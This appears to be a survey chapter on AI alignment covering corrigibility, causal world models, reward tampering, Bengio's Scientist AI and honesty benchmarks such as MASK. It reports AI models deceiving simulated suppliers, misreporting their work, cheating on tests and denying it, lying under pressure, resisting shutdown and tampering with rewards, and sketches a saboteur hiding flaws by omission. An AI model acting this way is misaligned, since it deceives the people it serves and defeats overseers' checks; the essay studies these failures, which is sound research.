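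The guarantee still holds approximately if the assistant learns its objectives with small errors, but reversing the sign of the first objective would be a large error. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can leave people worse off. Deference only helps if the overseers use it well, which is why an obedient AI is dangerous in the hands of a would-be dictator.

Some evidence suggests that language models become more corrigible when given a corrigible goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of changing a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. In one experiment, three language models told to pursue a transformed version of the goal of passing tests stopped trying to avoid being shut down for cheating. In a simple simulated environment, a trained agent with a transformed goal usually accepted shutdown. Agents that got extra rewards for accepting updates,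 or that were hard-coded to accept them, almost never behaved as intended.

These results come from changing the agent's goal without making the agent doubt itself. The language models in the first experiment were following a prompt, so it doesn't show that training would produce a lasting disposition. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several ways to train one, including rewarding models for deferring to simulated overseers.

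### Knowing which actions to ask about

Nayebi's assistant waits for approval before every action. That is impractical for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, because people would soon approve most of them without checking. A useful agent has to choose which actions to ask about, so some alignment researchers argue that even a corrigible agent is unsafe unless it can recognise high-impact actions.

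For example, a billing assistant might be about to delete a database table that it mistakes for an old copy. It would stop at once if anyone told it to, but it sees no reason to ask, so nobody finds out until the records are gone.

Recognising the danger here is a matter of competence. Nayebi's objective of avoiding irreversible changes compares what the assistant expects after an action with what it would expect if it did nothing. The penalty is larger if the action changes the prospects for a range of other goals, such as people being able to shut the assistant down. Because the comparison uses the assistant's own expectations, the lost records add nothing to the penalty if the assistant doesn't foresee that deleting the table will destroy them.

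Other researchers think fairly simple competence would be enough. An agent can tell that signing a permanent contract or using up a lot of resources is a big step without knowing whether it is worthwhile. On this view, an AI would have to be very clever in some ways and strangely stupid in others to plan such a step without realising that people would want a say.

However, current systems are often that uneven. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments could solve difficult software problems but greatly overestimated how often they succeeded. Simple rules about permanence and resources would probably catch most of the dramatic cases. They would help less with the database table case, which looks like routine tidying.

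The ability to recognise high-impact actions also fails the goal-swap test, since a saboteur could use it to find the most damaging changes.

### Humble language and accepting correction

Language models often say they might be wrong, but this can be a habit of style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese, in which speakers often claim ignorance before giving a detailed answer. The model expressed uncertainty more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), where it confidently made things up. The figures come from seven snapshots of a single training run, so the researchers call the finding suggestive.

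Training a model to have a low opinion of itself can change what it does as well as how it talks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Some reactions came from the point of view of someone who believes they are incapable, and others from that of someone who believes they are capable. The models trained on the first kind were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

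This shows that a model's apparent beliefs about itself can affect its behavior on unrelated tasks. But the effect in this case was to withhold correct answers, which makes a model less useful without making it more corrigible. A model that seems to believe it is incapable might give up on a task and still resist attempts to change its goal.

*Who Flips?* (2026) comes closer to studying correction by testing whether models change their answers in response to counterarguments. It also counts confident words and hedges, including "but", "while" and "may", in the models' responses, but treats these counts only as rough indicators of style. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of corrigibility either, because a sycophantic model will abandon a correct answer whenever a user objects.

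An intervention test would train a model to acknowledge its own fallibility and give it a goal that it was confident about. An operator and someone without authority over the model would then each try to change the goal. If the training had made the model corrigible, it would yield more often than before to the operator but not to the other person.

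## Causal reasoning

The billing assistant that mistook a live database table for an old copy failed because it didn't predict what deleting the table would do. Predicting the effects of an action requires a causal model, which represents what would change if something were altered. A system without one can still predict a great deal from what usually occurs together, as long as nobody interferes.

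### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose a company emails reminders to customers who are late paying. Of the customers who get a reminder, 60% pay that month, compared with 95% of those who don't. A system that predicts payments should therefore treat a reminder as a sign that the customer is less likely to pay. This association exists because the company only reminds people who are already late.

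Whether reminders work is a different question, which the company could answer by sending them to a random half of its late customers. If 60% of that half pay and only 50% of the other half do, reminders raise the chance of payment by 10 percentage points. This is the effect of an intervention. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who pioneered the mathematics of causation, writes P(pays | reminder) for the association and P(pays | do(reminder)) for the intervention.

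Whether a particular late customer who paid after a reminder would have paid anyway is a counterfactual question, and even the experiment doesn't settle it. If reminders never put anyone off, then 10 of every 60 customers who paid after a reminder did so because of it. But the experimental results fit equally well if reminders prompt some customers to pay and annoy others into not paying, in which case the number could be as high as 50 of the 60.

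### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent needs some causal knowledge to cope with changed conditions.

Their agent makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a network of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the score, which is true of most prediction tasks. The best decision must also vary with the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well by always making the same choice.

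Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is, but gives it no chance to retrain. The change, σ, might fix a variable at some value, shift it, or pick at random among several such changes. The agent's regret, which is how far its average score falls below the best achievable, must stay within a limit δ:

agent's average score under σ ≥ best average score under σ − δ

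This has to hold for every such change to any variable in the environment, including variables the agent can't observe. In almost all such tasks, anyone who knew what the agent would decide under each change could work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss some weak causal links.

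The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether a late customer will pay, and scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. An experimenter tells it that the company will send a reminder with probability r and will otherwise block the payment. If p is the chance that a customer pays after a reminder, the overall chance of payment is r × p, so a perfect agent bets on payment only when r × p is above 0.5. If it switches at r = 5/6, the experimenter can infer from its bets alone that p is 0.6. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch slightly early or late, and the same calculation would then put p between 0.57 and 0.63. By trying other mixtures of changes, the experimenter can recover the rest of the network, including the direction of its arrows.

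Associations alone would not have been enough, because the same records can fit a world where X causes Y and one where Y causes X, and the two worlds respond differently when someone intervenes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients first, so to judge who is at high risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

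They also proved a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any score that depends on the environment's variables. This matters for the goal-swap test because the model an assistant learns while protecting a company's accounts would be just as useful for robbing them. It would especially help the billing saboteur to know what causes an alert, and not just what tends to come before one.

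### Agents with long-term goals

A second theorem covers agents whose actions do change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true chance that an action taken in one state leads to some other state. The agent's choices then reveal P with an error of at most

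√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 steps and 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would have a maximum error of 0.07 at 1,001 steps.

The researchers get these estimates from either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to commit in advance to an action working either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. If the action works 60% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is below 60 and "at most k" when k is 60 or higher. In simulations, agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still extract models that were accurate on average.

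Later papers make weaker assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. It also proves that an agent's policy can reveal the effects of its actions but not, in general, counterfactuals, for the same reason that the reminder experiment couldn't reveal them.

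The theorems show that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent plans with it. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about how its environment works. The 2025 theorem also guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem. If two things in the environment vary together, an agent can pursue many goals without knowing which causes the other, but if conditions change, it may need to know.

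The theorems also don't show that any particular training method will work. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, an agent can't learn which one is right, so it won't be robust in the required sense. Existing systems, which are competent in some conditions and not others, may have only fragments of a causal model.

Still, if the theorems are sound, general competence requires causal knowledge. Developers who want capable agents therefore have reason to pursue it even without a safety argument. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the claim that general agents must have world models, and trains language models to simulate environments to build better agents.

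### Learning the wrong aim from a correlate

The agents discussed so far already have a goal. Causal knowledge may matter more for alignment earlier, while a system is still learning from people what its goal should be.

In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee by watching a person, and the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl and reach beside it, which works in every demonstration but fails when someone moves the bowl.

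*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this as a general problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common version, in which the imitator learns to predict the demonstrator's next action by repeating the previous one. This works well for predicting drivers, who mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, but a car that learned to drive this way might stop at a red light and never start again.

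De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with many possible causal structures, then let it act in the environment to find out which was right. They tested this remedy only in simplified settings. Making a system robust to unfamiliar situations doesn't necessarily help. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which methods for doing this provably have no effect, because an unobserved factor, the wind, distorts what the imitator learns from the demonstrations.

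The same confusion can affect a reward that a system learns from people's preferences. A small example shows why more data may not help. Suppose people prefer accurate answers, and a developer fits their choices with

reward = a × accuracy + b × length

If the more accurate answer in every comparison is also longer by the same amount, then any a and b with the same sum fit equally well, however many comparisons there are. The developer could end up with a = 0, which rewards length alone, and a system trained on that reward would pad its answers. But if people are indifferent between two equally accurate answers of different lengths, that single comparison shows that b should be 0.

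Developers of language models face this problem because they often train a reward model on human ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) links the resulting failures to correlates such as length and sycophancy, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names bullet points and a confident tone as further correlates.

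Recent remedies resemble the extra comparison above. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers, either making a real quality better or worse or changing only superficial features, and trains the reward model on both kinds of rewrite. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead tries to separate real qualities from superficial features inside the reward model, so that the superficial ones don't affect the reward.

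This work bears on alignment more directly than the theorems do, because it changes what the system learns to pursue. However, the designers have to decide which features are superficial. If raters enjoy flattery, then flattery causes higher ratings, and a perfect causal model of the ratings would include it. These methods can remove flattery from the reward only if the designers have decided that it shouldn't count.

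### A robot that can cover its camera

Once a system has the wrong goal, better causal knowledge won't correct it. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 when its camera shows no dirt. It can clean the room, which costs 0.3 in effort and works 80% of the time, or cover the camera, which costs 0.1 and always produces the reward:

| | Clean the room | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean room | 80% | 0% |
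| Chance of the reward | 80% | 100% |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value to a robot that wants the reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value to a robot that wants a clean room | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A cleaning robot whose goal is reward covers the camera that checks for mess, while one whose goal is cleanliness cleans the room. Both robots have the same accurate causal model, so the difference in their behavior comes entirely from their goals.

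Mistakes about causes can hide this difference. If the first robot believed that covering the camera worked only half the time, it would value that option at 0.4 and clean the room instead, so correcting its belief would make it cheat. The second robot might have noticed only that rooms are clean whenever the camera shows no dirt, and might cover the camera because it believed this would clean the room. It would stop if that belief were corrected. As with calibration, the same training helps one system do its job and helps the other avoid doing it.

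Covering the camera is reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces a reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists rewriting the reward function's code and influencing the people who train a learned reward.

### Causal analysis by designers

The robot's designers could have spotted the camera problem before they built it. One tool for this is the causal influence diagram, which Tom Everitt, a co-author of both theorems, developed with colleagues. It adds the agent's decision and its goal to an ordinary causal network. For the robot, the important paths are:

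decision → room → camera image → reward

decision → camera cover → camera image → reward

According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. The designers can see from the second path that covering the camera may meet both conditions. If the robot's goal depended directly on the state of the room, no path would run from the cover to the goal, and the robot would have no reason to touch the camera. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows how to read such incentives from the diagram and applies the idea to other concerns, such as an agent tampering with its shutdown signal.

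Here the designers do the causal reasoning, so the robot does not become more capable. They can improve its alignment by using the diagram to choose a better goal or remove a path that gives it an incentive to misbehave.

The diagram's accuracy depends on how well the designers understand the system, though. It shows the incentives of an agent that pursues the goal they have drawn, but a trained system may have learned a different goal. Linking the goal directly to the room is also harder in practice than in the diagram, because the robot needs some way to tell whether the room is clean, and any sensor gives it something new to tamper with.

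Researchers have proposed causal definitions of harm, intent and deception, but using them requires a causal model of the environment, which is usually hard to build. Richens and Everitt hope their theorem can help, because if capable agents must have such models, designers might be able to extract them. But the extraction method relies on the agent performing well whenever someone queries it, so an agent could sabotage it by deliberately choosing badly.

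### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero, wants to build a system that has the causal model but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

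*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal safety argument centred on a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

The Predictor's training data distinguish facts from claims. If a forum post reads "I don't want to be shut down", the data record that someone wrote those words. The Predictor has to explain why they wrote them, and the truth of the claim is one possible explanation. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, which may teach it to imitate the wish.

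Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Suppose a system forecasts bank failures, and its forecasts can start a run on a bank. If training rewarded it for forecasts that came true, it could learn to cause failures. The Predictor instead trains on a fixed dataset. Later events can enter the dataset for a future training run, but nobody selects the current Predictor for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

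Separate code uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm. It withholds the answer if that probability is too far above the probability of harm when the system gives no answer.

The main safety result has the form

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

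They argue that R is tiny because the Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in many safety checks in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan had to get past 30 checks, and each failed independently 10% of the time, the chance of all 30 failing would be one in 10³⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects.

The inequality is much easier to accept than the claim that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments rather than measurements. I doubt that errors can be treated as nearly independent, because a single error about how a toxin spreads could make the Predictor underestimate the danger in all 30 checks, even without a hidden goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor.

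Self-fulfilling forecasts are a further difficulty. A forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run might calm depositors enough to be right, and a forecast of 90% might frighten them enough to be right too, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the two. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in Scientist AI the surrounding code makes this choice. Bengio and colleagues require that code to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, so the preference for one future over another is at least visible.

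### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system can't learn causes from data alone and must either act or start with causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The author answered that a system relying on what people have written would be indexing knowledge and not doing science.

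The objection holds for purely observational data, but a passive learner can still study experiments that other people have run. A system that reads the results of the reminder trial can learn as much from them as the company that sent the emails. Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies and replicated measurements in the data. The Predictor can't run the next experiment by itself, so it may learn more slowly than an agent that can.

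The same post warns that a harmless question could have a dangerous answer. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The safety check is supposed to catch such answers, so its accuracy is very important.

A reader of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, another LessWrong post, doubted that the system would stay free of goals, because a powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and errors in its model of the world could make it act as if it had persistent goals. Consequence-invariant training removes one cause of this, but its formal version has gaps. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds of each move. A Predictor that meets their condition can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides, but it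 could still steer it towards 0.

The Predictor might also have knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by making the Predictor reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, but they admit that knowledge it can't put into words could stay hidden. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses Richens and Everitt's definition of an agent, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the general problem.

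Scientist AI is still far from finished. The 2026 paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no complete algorithm. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April, Bengio said that the Predictor could first serve as a monitor for existing agents. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and testing parts of the system. Some critics think Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

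Bengio also told Wiblin that the Predictor could become the basis of an agent, which would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one was to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety condition. This answers the complaint that customers want agents, but it brings back the goal-swap problem. The Predictor would be as accurate for a saboteur as for anyone else, so safety would depend on who sets the goals and whether the safety condition stays in place. Bengio acknowledges that people could remove the guardrail, and now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

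## Truthfulness, honesty and lying

Bengio's Predictor has to separate what someone wrote from what is true. Judging an AI system's own statements also involves what the system believes. When a billing assistant says something false, it may be lying or mistaken, and teaching it more about billing helps only with the mistakes.

### Belief, statement and fact

Suppose last night's refunds failed, and a manager asks the assistant whether they went out. The assistant may or may not know what happened, and it may say what it believes or the opposite:

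| | Says what it believes | Says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly believes the refunds failed | "They failed": true and honest | "They went out": false and dishonest |
| Wrongly believes the refunds went out | "They went out": false but honest | "They failed": true but dishonest |

Two of these answers are true, and one of those two is a failed attempt to deceive.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that cover these cases. For every statement S:

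truthful: if the system states S, then S is true

undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

honest: if the system states S, then it believes S

A system that is both honest and undeluded has to be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Honesty without accurate beliefs guarantees nothing about truth. A perfectly truthful system, on the other hand, would almost certainly be honest, since contradicting one's own beliefs is a poor way to be right every time. (A system that believes nothing and says nothing has all three properties, so developers also need to aim for informative answers.)

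A test that only checks whether answers are true mixes knowledge with sincerity. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions believes the right answer with probability a and says what it believes with probability h, independently. The share of its statements that are true is

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If a is 0.9 and h is 0.8, 74% of the model's statements are true. A perfectly honest model whose beliefs are right 74% of the time gets the same score. If more training raises the first model's a to 0.99, its score rises to 79%, although it is no more honest.

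If a system usually lies, better knowledge makes its statements true less often. For a system that is honest 30% of the time, raising the accuracy of its beliefs from 60% to 90% lowers the share of true statements from 46% to 34%. Its lies are false more often because the beliefs they contradict are more often correct.

### Why a rule might target falsehoods instead of lies

Evans and colleagues proposed laws or industry standards for AI speech based on truthfulness, with honesty as at most one component. Their main worry about honesty was that checking it requires knowing what a system believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie freely could build one whose beliefs nobody could read. Training might also make a system's beliefs harder to read without anyone intending it, if the system could earn more reward by lying.

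Responsibility for a deception can also be hard to assign in a system with many parts. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false, the company has deceived the public even though she hasn't lied. A network of AI systems could deceive people in the same way, with a less clear boundary between the speaker and the rest of the network.

If training rewards a system both for being honest and for saying something false, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. A developer could also induce the belief deliberately and switch it on only when the system talks to customers.

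Their proposed standard avoids these problems by prohibiting negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Applying it doesn't require establishing what the system believed or intended. They define an AI lie similarly, as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for whether it is true. A sales system that learned only from what customers bought could lie in this sense without believing its claims were false.

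This is a sensible standard for a regulator, because a falsehood can harm the listener whatever the speaker believed. But it includes competence by design. As AI systems get better at recognising falsehoods, a sincere mistake that was once acceptable could later count as negligence. Honesty is the part of truthfulness that depends on propensity, so it needs to be measured separately.

### TruthfulQA and sycophancy

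For several years, the best-known test in this area was TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built from questions that invite popular misconceptions. GPT-3, an older model, would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, for example. Larger early models did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at reproducing what people write, including superstitions.

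That made TruthfulQA look like a safety benchmark that models couldn't solve by becoming more capable. Then scores began to rise as models grew even larger, which is why *Safetywashing* found an 81.2% correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability.

Only some of the early failures were due to ignorance. Evans and colleagues note that simply prompting GPT-3 to answer accurately made it much more truthful. The model seems to have had many of the right answers available but given popular ones instead because such text usually continued that way. The test may therefore have measured something closer to a propensity at first, and something closer to knowledge once developers trained models to answer questions instead of just continuing text.

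TruthfulQA never compares an answer with what the model believes. A dishonest model could get full marks if it had no reason to lie about mirrors, while a sincere model that believed superstitions about them would fail. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for treating such scores as evidence of honesty. It cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which described the company's honesty tests as checking whether the model gave accurate and factual information.

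Sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear, got worse with capability in the *Safetywashing* study (−66.8%). A sycophantic model might say that the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked neutrally, but say Sydney to a user who has mentioned being sure that it is Sydney. Teaching the model more geography won't fix this, because it already knows the answer. Greater capability could make sycophancy worse because a stronger model is better at working out what the user thinks, but the study doesn't establish that this explains the result.

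A sycophantic answer isn't always a lie, however. Other people's confidence is a kind of evidence, and it may have changed what the model believes about Australia. To find out, someone has to measure the model's belief separately from its answer.

### How MASK measures lying

MASK does this by asking about the same fact in two ways. Each test example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers ask the model about it three times without pressure to answer either way, and add two related questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If all the answers are consistent, they treat the result as the model's belief.

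In a separate conversation, the model gets a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where the truth is inconvenient. A made-up prompt about the mammoths might make the model the zoo's publicist and ask it for an announcement that will sell tickets. Another language model then identifies which version of the proposition the response commits to. The response counts as a lie if that version contradicts the first model's belief, and as honest if it matches. Evasive answers and cases with no stable belief go into a third category. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

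The benchmark has 1,500 examples, including 500 that the researchers keep private so developers can't train on them. People wrote the pressure prompts, which come in six types. In some, the model receives private facts along with a reason to tell the user something else. Others ask it to defend an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

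These are the results for five of the models, with "neither" covering evasion, refusal and lack of belief:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

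No model was explicitly honest even half the time. The highest rate was 46% according to the paper's text and 47.6% according to its full results.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score. Taken at face value, this means that models trained with more compute tend to be more accurate but also to lie more.

### Does honesty really fall with scale?

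The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model can also score well by evading questions or having no beliefs. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, although Claude was explicitly honest more than three times as often.

The full results for 32 models imply a rank correlation of about +0.55 between accuracy and lying, but only about +0.10 between accuracy and explicit honesty. The more knowledgeable models were honest about as often as the others, but lied in many of the cases where a weaker model would have evaded the question or had no belief to contradict.

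A reader of the LessWrong post of *The MASK Benchmark* raised a concern about this score. The researchers replied that they had also tried excluding examples where a model had no belief, but had left this out of the main results because it meant comparing models on different sets of examples. Excluding them weakened the negative correlation with computation. The correlation disappeared when they also counted a model as lying on an example if it lied in any of ten attempts. In a note to the post, they said they weren't confident that honesty falls with scale, only that it doesn't improve.

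Scores have since risen a lot. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning on, avoided lying in 95.3% of the private examples on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard. The top score there is 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.1% on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard in September 2025, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish the best models. Evasive answers also count as successes. About 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or come from models with no clear belief, so even a model that almost never lies may be openly honest only about two-thirds of the time.

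The forum post *smarter models lie less* uses such results to argue that more capable models now lie less. It also gives several reasons for doubt. For example, safety training could explain the relationship, and a smart model might recognise that a scenario is fictional and pretend to be honest.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which tested seven models released after the original paper, supports neither trend. Accuracy still rose with computation. Most of the models were about as dishonest as the old trend predicted, or more so, but two that ranked at or near the top for accuracy were far more honest than predicted.

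The leaderboard shows a similar split between strong models released within a few months of one another in 2025. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning scored 87.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.9% and DeepSeek's updated R1 53.0%. Capability therefore neither guarantees nor prevents honesty on this benchmark, and how developers train the models probably matters more.

The original study also found that models differ in how much they appear to value honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes. Models with a stronger preference lied less, with a correlation of −51.9% when the analysis included cases with no belief. We would expect this if the benchmark measures a propensity, but it doesn't show that the preference causes the honesty,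 since the same training could produce both.

### Are these answers lies?

Whether the lies MASK counts are really lies depends partly on whether a consistent answer counts as a belief. Evans and colleagues expect a good account of AI beliefs to predict what a system does when it acts competently and to correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. MASK checks whether the model's statements are consistent, which is weaker evidence of belief. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital, and MASK's related questions go a small way towards testing this. Larger models pass MASK's consistency checks more often.

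MASK can catch a model that tells the truth without pressure and lies under pressure, but not one that tells the same lie in both cases. If a model planted a flaw in a billing system and denied it in every conversation, MASK would treat the denial as the model's belief and score it as honest.

As a further check on the benchmark's labels, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier response had been true. Its admissions and denials matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or lying. About 67% of those cases were labelled as lies, so a model that always confessed would have matched the labels that often. The self-reports still add some evidence that the labels distinguish lies from honest responses.

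Intent is harder to establish. The researchers excluded obvious fiction and avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which might lead a model to assume that nothing was at stake. But they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it separately. According to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, are direct requests for the model to take a position that contradicts its belief. Some models may be treating these as writing assignments.

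Even a knowing falsehood in these scenarios may not be a sign of misalignment. A model that follows an operator's instruction to hide a product defect from customers is dishonest towards the customers but aligned with the operator in Christiano's sense. A more honest model would disobey. This is a milder form of the dictator problem, and it means that MASK measures honesty towards an audience better than it measures honesty towards the people in charge, even though honesty towards the people in charge matters more for oversight.

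The way the researchers collected the prompts also affects the rates. Contributors wrote them to elicit lies from seven 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and the filtering kept only prompts that had produced a deceptive response, so the results don't estimate how often models lie in everyday use. Older models, which the contributors weren't targeting, might also look more honest than they are. This can't fully explain the trend, since Llama 3.1 8B was a target and still lied in only 23.5% of cases.

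Models can also lie when nobody has asked them to. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, while Grok 4.7 made it a written policy not to mention duplicate shipments. The suppliers were simulated, so the models may not have thought they were deceiving anyone real. But they used deception as a means to a goal, which is closer to what safety researchers worry about than writing a misleading press release on request.

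In other cases, it is unclear whether the model intends to mislead. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their finished work with no plan to do so in their written reasoning, where they may write only that they will now summarise what they did. The misreporting could be deliberate or a habit that training happened to reward. The study also found that models that cheat more on tasks tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, which hints at a general indifference to the truth. Evans and colleagues' definition of an AI lie would cover such a habit if training had selected it because it made the work look better.

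MASK's largest gap is that it counts only false statements, not omissions. Suppose the saboteur deletes the one test that would expose its flaw, then reports that all the remaining tests pass. The report is true, but it still deceives the manager. A model trained to do well on MASK could learn to deceive by omission instead of lying.

### A saboteur that doesn't lie

Honesty does better on the goal-swap test than any form of accuracy does. Suppose the saboteur keeps its bad goals but never says anything it doesn't believe. If the manager asks whether the saboteur has made changes it expects to harm the company, it can say yes or decline to answer, but it can't say no.

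Refusing to answer reveals a lot when most assistants have nothing to hide. Suppose 100 of 10,000 assistants are saboteurs, none of the 10,000 will lie, and a company asks each one whether it is a saboteur. Of the 9,900 helpful assistants, 99 (1%) decline to answer for harmless reasons. If all the saboteurs decline too, the company has 199 assistants to investigate, including every saboteur. But if the saboteurs can lie, they answer no like nearly all the others, and the company learns nothing from asking.

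Better knowledge gives the overseers no such advantage. A saboteur that understands the billing system perfectly can plant better flaws and, if it isn't honest, lie about them more convincingly.

This result assumes that the system stays honest when its goals change. A system that is honest only because honesty has served its goals so far will start lying once lying serves them better. So will a system that is honest because it cares about the people it works for, since changing its goals removes that motive. Honesty passes the test only if the system stays honest whatever else it wants, much as Nayebi's assistant waits for approval whatever its task is.

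Current models don't reliably disclose their conduct. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cheating on a test is much less serious than sabotage, but the results show that asking a model what it did isn't enough unless the model is honest.

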